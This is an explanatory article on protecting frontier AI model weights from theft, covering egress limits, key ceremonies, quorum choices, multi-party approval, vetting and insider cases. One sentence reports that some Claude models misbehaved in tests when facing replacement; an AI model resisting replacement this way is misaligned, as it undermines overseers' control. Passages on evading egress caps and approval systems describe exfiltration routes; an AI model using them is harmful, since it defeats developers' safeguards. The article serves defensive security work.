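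Frequency of use counts against the custodian of weights. Size is on the custodian's side.

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1 terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds. Slower connections make the difference plain:

| Outbound speed | Time to copy a 32-byte key | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
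|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Less than a millionth of a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 millionths of a second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.6 thousandths of a second | 2.5 years |

Any connection that can carry a one-line email can leak a 32-byte key, and a person could also write the key on a scrap of paper. Key custodians must therefore prevent even small leaks, while a custodian of weights can tolerate small leaks and concentrate on preventing a very large one.

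Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed using this by limiting the total data that can leave the servers running a model. In the best case, such a cap, called an egress limit, could prevent an attacker from extracting the weights even after taking full control of the servers. Where a cap that strict is not feasible, a looser one still means the attacker needs a substantial share of the outgoing traffic, which is harder to hide.

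Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however the attacker got in. Unlike most security measures, a limit on outgoing data works even if nobody anticipated the method of attack, provided that the limit itself holds.

A cap also gives defenders more time to notice a theft. If they have a 1% chance of noticing it on any given day, a nine-day theft would go unnoticed about 91% of the time, and one that took two and a half years would go unnoticed only about once in 11,000 attempts. In practice, the daily chance would vary, because an intruder who has stayed hidden for a month may have found a blind spot and could stay hidden for much longer.

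The advantage applies only to large secrets. A network limit would do little for the research know-how that RAND contrasts with weights.

### From a preliminary control to a hardware cap

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than the company's other new measures, many of which follow established practice. The company gave no figure for the limit. It expected to lower the rate over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even if much of the system was already compromised.

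To limit the data leaving its systems, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving and why, and it says this early work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Unusual bandwidth use can also trigger an alarm, after which security systems block the traffic. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

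The SL5 draft, written by a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from AI developers, among others, proposes "weight enclaves", isolated sections of an already air-gapped network, for every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights. Those systems include the ones used for training, answering requests and studying how the model works internally. Only approved, signed software may run inside an enclave. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

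Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. An intruder with an administrator's password could raise a limit set in software, but could not make a slow physical device faster. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even when monitoring fails. They also recommend monitoring, accounting for the bandwidth in use, and looking for data hidden inside normal output.

The draft does not yet set a number for the cap, which will depend on the model's size and the attackers its owner wants to defend against. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they are not.

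### Can a public service fit through the gap?

At 100 kilobits per second, a server can send 12,500 bytes each second, or about 3,000 tokens at four bytes per token. If each answer appears at 50 tokens per second, the connection can serve around 60 people at once.

Public services operate on a much larger scale. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet's model APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, or about 530 million a second. That total covers more than one model and may include the text customers send in, which an egress limit does not restrict. If only a tenth of it were outgoing text, that text would still need about 1.7 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in 80 minutes.

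The company could divide the service into thousands of clusters and cap each one. A thief with access to only one cluster would again need two and a half years. But each cluster has a complete copy of the weights, so a thief inside 100 of them could take a different hundredth from each and finish in nine days. The effective limit is the sum of the caps on all the clusters the thief can reach. Clusters in one company tend to run the same software under the same administrators, so someone who can break into one can quite likely break into many.

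Compression lets a connection carry more text. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model at both ends to predict the next token, so that the sender transmitted only enough information to correct the prediction. With small add-ons trained for particular subjects, this brought ordinary chat text below two bits per token. A 100-kilobit-per-second connection could then carry more than 50,000 tokens a second, but Alphabet's outgoing traffic would still be about a thousand times too much on the assumption above. Both ends must also calculate exactly the same predictions, because a tiny rounding difference between two chips can garble the rest of the message.

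In a much more drastic test by the same researchers, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, so only ten bits had to leave Opus. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38% of them. A developer could use this design to limit very tightly the data leaving a strong model, while a weaker model outside that limit wrote the replies.

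The ten bits account for less of the improvement than those results suggest, because Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it recovered 7.9% of the problems with Opus's help and 6.5% without. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied, which it would not have with a real customer. The experiment supports the idea of a gateway model, but a company could not yet offer customers Opus-quality answers this way.

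Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty because their network has no public customers. They mainly have in mind a developer whose models do AI research inside the company. Even there, they suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as sending only the model's conclusions without its reasoning, or having the strong model send out a plan that weaker models carry out. These methods would suit internal research, but they would not make it possible to serve a chatbot with a billion users under a 100-kilobit limit.

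### Ways around the limit

The copying times above are for a full-sized file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. A copy that takes two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second would take 58 days with 16-fold compression and nine days with 100-fold. A custodian should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. A cap that allowed for 100-fold compression would leave the public service in the example with a hundredth of the room.

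A thief may also have a head start, such as an encrypted backup already copied from a storage company with weaker security. The thief then needs only the data key, which can cross a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in under three milliseconds, so the size of the weights no longer slows the theft. An egress limit works only if the keys to outside copies stay in the enclave, or if those copies are as hard to reach as the enclave itself. A similar problem arises when a developer has fine-tuned a model whose original weights are public, because a thief needs only the changes, which can be a small file.

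Data also leaves a data centre by routes other than the one that carries the model's answers. Servers send logs to monitoring systems, copy files to backup sites and accept connections from administrators. A single fast route without a cap would defeat the caps on the others. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends restricting and monitoring every outbound channel. It also proposes that servers send messages only in reply to requests. This would stop an intruder inside from starting a transfer, although an accomplice posing as a customer could still send requests from outside.

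Some very large transfers are legitimate. A developer that trains a model at one site and serves it from ten others has to send out the whole file, which the cap is meant to prevent. The SL5 draft would have staff carry such files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. That is reasonable for a finished model, which has to be moved only once. It is much harder for training spread across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft raises the possibility of delivering these updates physically once a day, but calls this speculative and says such training may prove infeasible.

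A network limit cannot stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage device. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The theft of a card holding encrypted weights is harmless if the key was kept elsewhere, but a network limit offers no protection if an employee has managed to save readable weights to the card. Preventing this requires physical controls similar to IANA's. Thiergart and colleagues ask for guarded entrances that admit one person at a time, and for two people to be present wherever the weights are within reach.

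## What would a key ceremony for model weights look like?

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some users prefer an old model to its successor, and researchers still have things to learn from it. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Most speculatively, the models might have interests of their own. Anthropic calls the promise "small and low-cost", which is true of the disk space, but somebody also has to make sure that no one steals the files over the next twenty years and that the company can still open them afterward.

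IANA has a similar task with its root key backups, so archiving retired models is the clearest present use for a key ceremony. Suppose a developer has just finished training a one-terabyte model and wants an archive copy that no employee can open alone. The procedure is only an illustration, but most of its parts come from existing ceremonies.

### Sealing the model

An administrator reads out the script and an engineer handles the machines. Seven custodians each take away a smartcard. Two witnesses, at least one from outside the company, record the time of every step and any departure from the script.

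1. Staff take an HSM and a computer out of sealed bags. Neither has a network connection. The witnesses check the bag numbers against the previous log. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) lists what the records need to establish about an HSM at this point: that it has stayed in its secure location, that nobody has altered it, and that nobody has used it since the last recorded use.
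2. The HSM generates the key-encryption key and splits it by Shamir's method into seven shares, any three of which can rebuild it. It writes one share to each custodian's card.
3. The engineer connects a drive containing the finished weights. The computer displays the file's hash, and the witnesses compare it with the hash that the training team signed when training ended.
4. The HSM generates a data key and gives it to the computer, along with a copy encrypted under the key-encryption key. The computer encrypts the weights, which takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. It writes the result and the encrypted data key to two new drives, one for each of two sites.
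5. The HSM erases the key-encryption key and the engineer restarts the computer. Three custodians insert their cards, the HSM rebuilds the key and decrypts the data key, and the computer opens the archive and checks the hash. Two more rounds are enough to test the other four cards.
6. The HSM erases the key again. Staff shred the computer's own drives and the one that brought the weights, and everyone signs the log.

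Between ceremonies, the complete key exists nowhere. IANA's HSMs have to keep the root key because it is used every quarter. An archive may stay shut for ten years, so its HSM can be left empty, and a burglar who breaks into it will find no key.

The most dangerous moment is step 4, when the computer holds both the readable weights and the data key. Anyone who copies the 32-byte key can later decrypt either drive without any custodian's help. *Threat Model*, written by the security firm Distrust for custodians of digital assets, therefore calls for two people to watch over the ceremony laptop from the day of purchase, and for several parties to compile its software separately and check that their results match. In its ceremony guides, Distrust also asks every participant to read the whole procedure beforehand, since a witness who doesn't understand a step can't object to it.

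The log includes the hash of the encrypted file. The company can publish this hash because it reveals nothing useful about the weights. Anyone who examines a drive years later can use the hash to check that the file is unchanged.

### Moving, restoring, retiring and destroying

The later events need different people, mainly because only some of them involve the key.

| Event | Who takes part | What goes in the log |
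|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Administrator, engineer, all seven custodians, two witnesses | Hashes of the readable and encrypted files, device and card numbers, what staff shredded |
| Moving a stored copy | Two couriers, and an administrator and a witness at each site | Seal numbers, the time of each handover, the encrypted file's hash at both ends |
| Restoring a backup | Administrator, engineer, any three custodians, two witnesses | Who asked and why, which machine received the data key, the hash of the restored weights |
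| Retiring a model | The same people, plus whoever runs the public service | Each serving copy and its deletion, the result of a test restoration |
| Destroying a copy | Administrator and two witnesses, plus the custodians if the key goes too | Drive and card numbers, footage of the shredding |

Moving a stored copy is the simplest case. The custodians don't need to travel, because the couriers cannot decrypt the drive as long as the custodians' cards never travel with it. Thiergart and colleagues would also move weights between enclaves on encrypted media, but they say little about the journey beyond asking for "appropriate physical safeguards". In the design described here, the witness at the origin records the seal, the couriers stay together, and the receiving site checks the seal and recomputes the hash before it signs for the drive.

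If the destination will run the model, it also needs the data key. Three custodians then meet at the origin, and the HSM there re-encrypts the data key with the public key of the destination's HSM. The witnesses must confirm that this public key belongs to the destination, for instance by reading its hash aloud over a call, because otherwise an impostor could substitute a different one. The encrypted data key can go over a network while the drive goes by road.

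If a drive is lost, the developer cannot get back whatever a finder has copied, but it need not discard the model. The custodians can meet, re-encrypt the surviving copy under new keys and destroy the old cards. The missing drive is then useless unless someone kept the old data key or enough of the old shares to rebuild the key that encrypts it.

To restore a backup, someone who is not a custodian files a request naming the machine and the reason. Three custodians check the request and insert their cards, and the HSM then releases the data key to that machine. Staff should then re-encrypt the archive with a new data key and destroy the old drives, because the old key has been on a working computer.

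A restoration could take days if the custodians live far apart. A company losing revenue every hour will be tempted to keep another backup that its engineers can open in minutes, and a thief would target that backup instead.

### What retirement means in practice

A model may stay in use after it is retired, so retirement may not be the moment to move its weights into secure storage. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept offering it to all paying users of its chatbot and, on request, for use in other companies' software. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 but that programmers could still use it through the API. The deletion of the last serving copy calls for a ceremony, because after that the model can be restored only from the archive.

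The script should therefore require a full test restoration before that deletion. It should also require the drive to hold the software, a description of the architecture, and a set of prompts with the model's recorded answers, along with the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* mentions the company's hope of making past models publicly available again. By then the original software may no longer run on any chip the company owns. Engineers could rebuild from the archived software and description, then check the rebuilt model's answers against the recorded ones.

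OpenAI has been less definite about preservation. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, as quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called in July 2026 for OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October 11.

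Publishing the weights would end custody. A developer can promise not to delete the weights and still keep custody of them, but outsiders cannot check such a promise, whether it comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. A test restoration every few years, using the recorded prompts in front of outside witnesses, would show that the file still exists and still works.

Destruction is harder to demonstrate. Shredding a drive destroys only one copy of the weights, while destroying the custodians' cards makes every copy encrypted under that key unreadable, including any the company has lost track of. Shredding five of the seven cards is enough, because the two remaining shares reveal nothing about the key. But this works only if nobody has duplicated a card or kept the data key. Smartcards are built to prevent duplication, but witnesses at the shredding cannot check what a custodian did with a card over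 the previous five years.

### Why three of seven?

A quorum has to guard against theft and against loss. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to help a thief, and that the chances are independent. The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is

35 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.000258.

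Adding the much smaller chances of four, five, six and seven gives 0.000264, or about 1 in 3,800.

The company loses the key if five or more custodians are unavailable, since at most two are then left. If each is dead, unreachable or holding a broken card with probability 0.05, the chance of losing exactly five is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0000059.

With six and seven included, it comes to about 1 in 166,000. The same assumptions give very different results for other quorums:

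| Quorum | Enough corrupt custodians to open the archive | Too few available to open it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 140 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 166,000 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 187,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 270 |

A key is easiest to lose when every holder must take part, even though that rule looks safest. In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three parts were required. One trustee irretrievably lost their part, so IACR declared the election void, started a new one, and announced that two of the three parts would be enough in future (IACR, 2025).

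Cryptographers can vote again, but a developer that loses the key to its only copy of a retired model has lost the model. A threshold of three of seven is sensible for that archived copy. For a current frontier model, preventing theft matters more than preventing loss, because the company has plenty of other copies to restore from but cannot undo a theft. It would do better with a threshold of four of seven, or even five, as IANA requires for recovering its backups.

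### When custodians fail together

These odds assume that each custodian is corrupted independently, but real custodians share risks, such as a common employer. Suppose four of the seven work for the developer, and there is a 1% chance that somebody gains control over all its staff, perhaps a chief executive who orders them to cooperate. The chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 1 in 3,800 to about 1 in 97, nearly all of it from that shared risk. If only two of the seven are employees, whoever controls them still has to find a third person, and the chance is about 1 in 820.

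Distrust goes further and tells designers to assume that at least one team member is always compromised. If one of seven custodians is certainly corrupt and each of the others has a 2% chance of being corrupt, a thief needs only two more, and the chance of getting them is about 1 in 176.

Where the cards are kept also matters, because if an earthquake destroys five cards in one city, nobody can open the archive again. Distrust's design puts custodians on different teams and in different regions, partly to guard against natural disasters and war. Each card also has a backup holder, who can use it if the first holder is unavailable. This makes loss less likely but gives a thief a second person to bribe for each share.

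Legal orders are the hardest to design around. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. Lawyers might argue over whether holding a share of a key counts as access to a model. If it does, a similar order could suspend every foreign custodian of a US archive on the same day.

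No choice of quorum avoids this problem, whether it is four of seven custodians or six of eleven. A government that can compel the American custodians can open the archive if there are enough of them to meet the quorum. If there are too few, it can keep the archive closed by barring the other custodians. Spreading the shares across countries can only change which of these two powers a government has.

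### Staff, outside trustees or a government?

Employees are the obvious custodians because the company can vet them, monitor them and call them in at short notice. They are also better placed than outsiders to judge whether a request to restore a model makes sense. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two people to authorise any operation on the most sensitive weights, including at least one from the highest of five staff tiers, whose members go through in-depth interviews and intensive monitoring. But all employees answer to the same management, and they may scatter if the company fails. Anthropic's promise covers only the company's lifetime, but an archive meant to outlast its owner would need custodians who stay in the role after the owner is gone.

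Outside trustees can refuse an improper order from management without losing their jobs. They also have no routine access to the drives, so three corrupt trustees would still need help from someone inside the company. But they don't have corporate security teams to protect them, so a foreign intelligence service may find them easier to approach. They may also know too little about the company to recognise a dishonest request. IANA's outsiders have an easier task, since they can compare what they are signing with a public routine that hardly changes between quarters.

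A government agency has security clearances, counterintelligence staff and secure buildings that no company can match. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states without government help. One share in seven would give an agency neither control nor a veto. But its government can already put pressure on the other custodians, as the June order suggests, so the share would add to a power that is already large. Foreign customers and governments would probably trust the archive less if an agency held a share.

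For a retired model, a reasonable mix of keyholders would be two employees and five outsiders with different employers, one of them perhaps nominated by a public archive. Management could then not open the archived weights alone, and the weights could outlast the company. For a current model, the company will want more of its own people because it may need the backup quickly. A quorum of four would let it appoint three employees without giving them control.

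### Copies outside the ceremony

The root key was generated inside an HSM, so IANA can be fairly confident that no stray copies exist. Weights cannot be generated inside one, because training them takes months on thousands of accelerators. By the time the seven custodians meet, the training system has saved many checkpoints, and researchers may have copied some of them to other machines. The step 3 hash confirms that the custodians are sealing the right file, but it would be the same if someone had copied that file the week before.

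Even a perfect log of how people handled the copy in the safe cannot prove that no other copy exists. This matters most when weights have to be destroyed. If a regulator ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, the developer could shred every drive on its list in front of witnesses, and the regulator would still have to trust that the list was complete.

The developer can make the list more trustworthy by sealing the model as soon as training ends, recording every machine that has held readable weights, and letting the witnesses compare that record with storage and network logs. These steps would probably reveal a forgotten checkpoint. They might miss a copy made by an administrator who could also edit those logs, and that administrator would not need any role in the ceremony.

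## Can approval by several people stop an insider?

An administrator who can copy weights and edit the logs is dangerous because they can do both without anyone else's approval. Multi-party authorization blocks a sensitive action until at least one other authorized person approves it. It applies the quorum of a key ceremony to everyday work, replacing the safe with software and the trustees with colleagues.

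### From request to expiry

Suppose a training run crashes overnight and an engineer needs to examine a damaged checkpoint. In a well-designed system the engineer has no permanent access to the weights, and gets temporary access like this:

1. The engineer asks for one operation on one file, such as reading a particular checkpoint for two hours, and gives a reason, ideally with a link to the crash report.
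2. The system checks that the engineer's job allows such a request and sends it to a second person who knows the work well enough to judge it.
3. The approver reads the request, asks about anything odd, and accepts or refuses. Approving takes a physical login device, so a stolen password isn't enough.
4. The system issues a temporary credential that works only for that operation on that file.
5. A log records who asked, why, who approved and what the engineer then did. Neither of the two can alter it.
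6. After two hours the credential stops working.

Requiring approval by several people also helps against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over one engineer's account still needs a second person's approval. It catches some honest mistakes too, such as a command that would delete the wrong backup.

When the engineer's access expires, they still have anything they copied. Approving a diagnostic program that runs on a guarded machine and returns a short report is therefore safer than approving a download.

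### Approving the program as well as the person

Most reads of a model's weights come from the program that serves customers, which doesn't request approval. If an insider adds a few lines of code that hide pieces of the weights in the program's error reports, the weights will leak through access the program already has, and no approver will see a request.

So the developer also has to control the code. An engineer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the main version. A build server turns the reviewed text into a runnable program and signs it. The machines that hold weights start only programs with a valid signature. Without the signature, an insider could show the reviewer a harmless version and install a different one. The build server also becomes a target, because whoever controls it can have bad code signed. Distrust advises that several parties separately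 compile the software for ceremony laptops and compare results, which would help here too.

One code review can cover billions of reads, so it deserves far more time than a request for two hours' access. Even a careful reviewer can miss a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming error, and an insider who writes one can claim it was an accident.

Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold the weights, where only signed programs may run. Many researchers spend all day typing commands and checking the results, and they could not work that way there. Experiments that AI models write and run could skip full human review, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

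A researcher who studies the weights themselves has to work where they are stored. If the researcher tries ten variations of an experiment a day, each would need its own review, unless reviewers approved one program flexible enough to run all ten. A flexible program is harder to review because the reviewer has to consider everything it could do under any settings.

Approved programs can also be dangerous in combination. One might save part of a chip's memory to a file for debugging, and another might send debugging files to an outside support team. An HSM has the same weakness when two individually harmless commands together reveal a key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such combinations. One remedy they consider is to run only larger, merged routines that someone has verified both alone and together, though this makes the software more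 complicated.

### From a proposal to a draft standard

Anthropic publicly proposed two-party control for frontier AI systems in 2023. When it tightened its security in May 2025, two-party authorization for access to weights was among more than 100 controls. The company also introduced stricter procedures for approving changes to its systems and allowed only listed programs to run on certain machines. These measures mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

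The industry's own baseline is similar. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of frontier AI companies, recommends requiring two or more privileged administrators for security-critical tasks. It also recommends dividing work so that no individual or team acting alone can carry out an operation with broad effects.

The SL5 draft of 2026 would require dual authorization for operations on the most sensitive weights and their keys, and it extends the two-person rule to anyone inside the protected area. A custodian would have to escort repair technicians and employees from the second-highest vetting tier the whole time they were inside, and staff would log everything these visitors did.

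Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce dual authorization. One is approval software that can open the file by itself but is programmed to do so only after two people approve. The other is to split a key between custodians, which is stronger because no single person or program can open the file alone. Splitting the key suits a backup that stays sealed for months. Software is more practical for an engineer who needs one checkpoint at three in the morning, but the company then has to protect the software.

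### What insiders have actually done

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. He copied the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

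A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

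Requiring a second person to approve access to weights would have made no difference, because Ding took documents rather than weights. Requiring approval for each document would probably have failed too, since an engineer usually has good reasons to read about the systems he works on. Requiring approval for uploads to personal accounts might have stopped this method, but he could have photographed his screen instead. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped. Two thousand pages of plain text are roughly 6 megabytes, which even a 100-kilobit-per-second connection can carry in eight minutes.

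The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is discouraging for anyone who runs security at an AI company, because a feeble method kept working for almost a year, though it may reassure people worried about Chinese intelligence. The sentence was light compared with some others for stolen technology. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles announced a 46-month sentence for an engineer who had transferred more than 3,600 files, in a case about missile-detection technology developed for the US government.

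The most recent case is still an allegation. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fired him. According to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), the company said it had evidence that he planned to plant more devices, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A court has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI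 Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

No approval system would have stopped the recorder, because plugging a device into a television doesn't require a request. Physical security rules might have stopped it. The engineer had no authority to use the room, and Tucker notes that it had no security camera at the time. Under a two-person rule, he would have needed an accomplice or a companion who failed to notice what he was doing.

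The leaks of Meta's model in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024 apparently came from people outside the companies who had permission to hold copies. A second approver at either company would presumably have agreed to provide those copies, since the company planned to share them. Approval in such cases comes too early to control what recipients do with their copies. To keep control, the developer has to keep the model on its own machines and let partners use it there.

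The strongest case for requiring a second approver is the October intrusion at Fireworks AI, in which an outsider used internal credentials. If opening customers' models had required another person's login device, one stolen credential should not have been enough, though it might have been if it belonged to a program with standing access.

None of these cases involved an employee copying a frontier model's weights, which is the theft that multi-party authorization is mainly designed to stop. They do suggest that an insider who has trouble copying weights has other things worth stealing.

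### How approval fails

The most common failure is that approvers stop reading the requests. If an approver sees 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, they will see a malicious one about every nine months. The rest come from colleagues doing their jobs, who are annoyed by a refusal. After a few weeks, most people would approve requests automatically.

Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners and keep them alert by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images. A developer could likewise insert one fake bad request in every hundred. The approver would see one every two days, and the developer would learn how many get approved.

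Narrow permissions also help. Suppose an approver notices only 10% of bad requests. A thief who needs one broad permission succeeds 90% of the time. If each permission covers so little that the theft takes 20 requests, the thief gets all of them approved only about 12% of the time. This assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, which is optimistic, because someone who didn't read the first request may not read the twentieth either. Sending the requests to different approvers makes the assumption more reasonable.

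Two people can also collude, and the risk depends largely on who chooses the approver. If requesters can pick anyone from a list of 200, one corrupt friend can approve every theft. If the system picks at random, the friend is chosen for about one request in 200. But a thief could keep withdrawing requests and trying again, with about a 39% chance of drawing the friend within 100 attempts. The system should therefore keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and report people who withdraw many requests. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues build their draft, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

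An approver may also agree out of fear. A foreign government might threaten the approver's relatives, or a manager might want something finished before a launch. Choosing approvers from outside the requester's line of management protects against pressure from a manager. Against a serious threat, a compulsory delay is more useful. If a bulk copy of the weights can't begin until a day after approval, and the security team is told of the approval immediately, there is a day for the approver to ask for help and for others to question the request.

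Companies usually keep a way for one person to act alone in an emergency, because mandatory delays and second approvers would slow the response. An attacker may cause an outage to get this emergency access. Limiting it to actions that fix outages reduces the damage an attacker can do. Such actions include restarting a service or restoring the previous signed version of its software, neither of which requires anyone to see the weights. One person should also be able to shut a system down or cancel a colleague's access, because a mistake would interrupt service for some hours, whereas releasing the weights can't be undone.

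The administrators of the approval system can get around all these precautions. One of them might add a fictitious colleague to the list of approvers, extend a credential, or switch the check off for a minute. The company can require approval for changes to the approval system, but someone also maintains the machine that enforces that requirement. The chain has to end in something that no individual can change, such as a signing key in an HSM that needs several people's smartcards. The logs should go directly to a different team, so that an administrator who switches off the check can't also delete the evidence. Even then, these controls cover only the developer's staff, and a cloud provider's employees may have their own ways into the machines.

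### Five tiers of vetting

Approval by several people works better if they are unlikely to be spies. The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close it brings someone to the weights and to critical infrastructure.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic background checks, then periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
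| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, working under dual authorization |
| SenL-5, weight custodians | The same interviews, then intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Special custodian rules, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for people in the lowest tier and every 13 months for those in the highest, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring reveals a problem.

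Repeating the screening after hiring matters. According to Reuters' account of the prosecution's case, Ding started stealing three years after he joined Google, while a Chinese start-up was courting him. Screening at hiring could not have found a plan that probably didn't exist yet. A later check might have found his outside roles, though he was hiding them.

Companies can't investigate people the way governments can. Thiergart and colleagues rely on sources that private employers may lawfully use, and they call private vetting "inherently limited". In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigator's report must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and get written permission, and the candidate has the right to request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that this can prevent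 checks for foreign influence altogether, because investigators don't want to show a suspected agent what they know.

The government could help with vetting by keeping the sensitive material itself and sending the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists vetting help among the things agencies may offer AI companies. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* now describes two routes: a formal partnership that uses government investigators, and the five tiers for companies that have to manage alone. The partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Under it, an employee could also lose a job over a secret finding and have no way to correct it.

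Just Security recommends screening staff for conduct and connections, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there, with the closest scrutiny for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Excluding foreigners would be simpler, but labs would lose a lot of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

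Export law complicates this further, because US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the country as an export to that employee's country. A company may need a separate licence for each person and must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Such restrictions can arrive suddenly, as with the June order against Anthropic's models, which the government lifted on June 30.

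Even good vetting flags many more loyal people than disloyal ones. Suppose two in every 1,000 employees are disloyal, and a check flags 80% of disloyal people and 5% of loyal ones. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result. Among 1,000 employees, the check flags about 50 loyal people and one or two disloyal ones. If only 20 people can reach the weights, it wrongly flags about one. Reducing the number of people with access therefore helps at least as much as improving the check.

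The two-person rule increases the number of custodians a site needs. Keeping two in a building around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, even without allowing for illness or holidays. Each one needs interviews, continuous monitoring and a new screening about once a year. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a company that started vetting custodians on the day it decided would have little time left to train them.

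### When the colleague is an AI agent

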